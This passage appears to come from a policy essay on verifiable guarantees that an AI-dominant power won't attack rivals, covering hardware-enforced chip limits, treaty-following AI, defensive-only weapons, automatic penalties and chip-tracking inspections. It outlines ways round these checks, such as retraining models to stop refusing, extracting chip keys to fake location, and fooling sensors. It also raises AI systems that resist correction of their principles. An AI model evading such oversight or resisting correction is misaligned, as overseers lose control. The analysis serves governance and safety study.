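The technology for FlexHEGs isn't ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In February 2026, Patell and Guest still cited an estimate of "several years" for the technology. These estimates may refer to different versions, but a government that wanted FlexHEGs in place before an intelligence explosion could easily be too late.

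Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder device that would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. This would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions, which requires sending only text in and out, but would hinder training one large model across many groups, which requires constantly exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. At one megabyte a second, sending a terabyte would take about 12 days, while the connection could carry well over a hundred thousand words of text a second. The limit would also make it slow to steal the model's weights. However, better methods of training across distant data centres could make the limit less effective, because they need fewer and smaller exchanges.

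### Removing the option to attack

A dominant power may be willing to forfeit a deposit in order to attack. Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make an attack difficult or impossible. These avoid the question of how large a penalty must be, which caused much difficulty in their signalling game.

#### AI that refuses

AI companies write documents, often called model specifications, that set out how their models should behave. The United States could require these documents to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and companies could train their models to follow them. A related proposal is treaty-following AI, which would refuse to help its own government break an agreement such as the UN Charter.

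A specification like this would be a mild signal of good intentions even if it were easy to get around. Making it a guarantee is much harder. Users still get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. A rival would need proof that the original model refuses and that nobody has altered it since. Scher and Thiergart think treaty-following is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but could be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

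#### Weapons that work only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their offensive use. A missile might fire only after its sensors had confirmed an attack. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised use, are a partial precedent. But those locks restrain individual officers, whereas an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned it.

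Both sides would have reasons to trick the sensors. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each would also favour sensors that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest think geographical limits might be easier to agree on. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace only needs to detect its location, while one that responds to aggression needs a way to determine who started the war.

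Weapons that can fire only in defence would also have to make up most of the American arsenal. If they made up nine tenths of it, China would still worry about the remaining tenth.

#### Automatic loss after an attack

*Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if the leader struck first. For example, a device might cut the power to its military data centres. This would penalise the attack rather than block it, but no foreign government would have to be strong enough to impose the penalty.

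Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule the next month. But enforcement still depended on governments, and Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions.

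A machine that cut off electricity wouldn't need their cooperation, but it might respond to a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 18%. An enemy might also cause one by forging evidence of an American attack. Letting officials cancel the penalty would solve this, but an aggressive government would cancel it too.

### Four ways round the limits

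Patell and Guest raise four difficulties that apply to these devices to varying degrees. The leader might have a secret AI system, use force to seize or disable the device, build a successor AI without the limits, or use inventions its AI had already produced. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each device would still help.

| Device | Secret AI system | Seizure or tampering | Unrestricted successor | Existing inventions |
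|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided weights | No | Partly | No | No |
| Chips held abroad | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chips that enforce rules | No | Partly | Yes, if it uses those chips | No |
| AI that refuses | No | No | No | No |
| Weapons that work only in defence | No | Partly | No | No |
| Automatic loss after an attack | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

#### Secret systems

Inspectors would have to check for hidden AI systems as well as examine the ones they know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory and then count them at each site. They could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be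 within 300 kilometres of the server. This check would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it to reply from somewhere else.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts an agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead.

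Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a few small hidden groups would matter little. But if a country had ten million such chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could reach that limit in about seven hours. They could reach the limit of 10²⁷ in MacAskill's plan in about 290 days.

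Chips that inspectors know about could also be doing forbidden work. A data centre could keep a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors could re-run some of it to see whether the results match. If 1% of the entries were false, re-running 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry. Neither country would want to reveal its secrets, so both would need to trust the data centre that did the checking. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve.

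Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help reveal whatever chip counts miss. Neither needs new technology, and a secret project large enough to matter would probably employ people who knew it was illegal. This safeguard becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the staff's work.

#### Seizure by force

A government strong enough to overpower its rival could presumably also capture some chips in a neutral country. Patell and Guest reply that the host country could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The leader would have to strike the rival and the host at once, which is harder than striking one.

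Dividing the deposit among several sites makes it even harder to capture. If the leader had an independent 90% chance of capturing each of five sites intact, it would have only a 59% chance of capturing them all. But dividing the deposit would not help against a cyberattack that disabled every site's defences at once.

The leader could avoid a fight by threatening the countries that host its chips. The volunteers who guard the internet's backup key are useful because hardly anyone has a reason to threaten them. Countries holding a superpower's chips would face enormous pressure, and a small ally that relied on American protection might not dare to destroy the chips. A host with its own nuclear deterrent could more credibly threaten to do so, but the United States would be less willing to send it chips.

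#### Successors without the limits

AI already helps to build new AI, so a model that refuses to attack other countries could still help to build one that would not refuse. Patell and Guest discuss a chain of guarantees in which each model would help to build a successor only if the successor had the same limits. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the limits on, they would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations, and an intelligence explosion might produce ten generations quickly.

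Another objection concerns safety. If AI systems resisted any change to their principles, engineers couldn't correct a mistake in those principles, and a group that gained control of the process could lock in its own principles for good.

Limits in the hardware avoid some of this, because a new model would still have to run on the restricted chips. To get around the limits, the leader would need a new supply of chips, and producing one secretly would take years unless AI made it much faster. Automatic degradation could also apply if inspectors detected an attempt to build unrestricted systems, so the leader would lose its existing assets.

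#### Inventions that remain

Suppose an AI designs a cheap defence against nuclear missiles, and its owners then delete the AI in front of Chinese inspectors. The owners would still have the design, so dividing the weights or restricting the chips at that point would achieve very little.

The limits would therefore have to cover the research as well. This would hinder civilian work, because much of what helps in designing weapons also helps in designing medicines, materials and satellites. A model that refused every project with a possible military use would be little help to scientists.

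Chips held abroad and automatic degradation work better because they penalise an attack regardless of what made it possible. But a dominant power may be able to withstand or escape the penalties. To be believed, a leader would need to combine these measures with limits on the AI itself. It could also share some of the inventions. If China had the same missile defence as the United States, the American system would be much less threatening, though both countries might then be more willing to risk a war.

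### How good does a guarantee have to be?

None of these devices comes close to making an attack impossible. Patell and Guest reply that this may not matter, because an uncertain rival may need only some extra reassurance. Weapons that would probably work in defence but probably fail in a first strike would already change the rival's calculations.

In the earlier example, the rival saw a 30% risk of being trampled and would tolerate only 20%. A device with a 40% chance of stopping the United States would reduce the risk to 18%, so the rival would wait. The threshold for sabotage was only 2%, so the device would have to work more than 93% of the time to prevent it.

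Several mediocre devices might work well together. If three each had an even chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail only one time in eight, cutting the risk from 30% to just under 4%. In practice they would often fail together, because a secret project could evade divided weights, restricted chips and models that refuse requests all at once. If there were a 10% chance of such a project, no number of these devices could bring the risk below 3%. Better inspections would therefore reduce the risk more than another device of the same kind.

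The United States seems very unlikely to accept the strongest of these measures now, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. Those measures would require it to give up some of its sovereignty, and most are years from being ready. Inspectors could start counting chips much sooner. Scher and Thiergart note that this requires access to data centres but no new technology. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site while engineers developed tamper-resistant chips. Starting early would also give inspectors records from a time when the leader had less reason to hide anything. In South Africa, inspectors had to work out from old factory records how much uranium the country had made.
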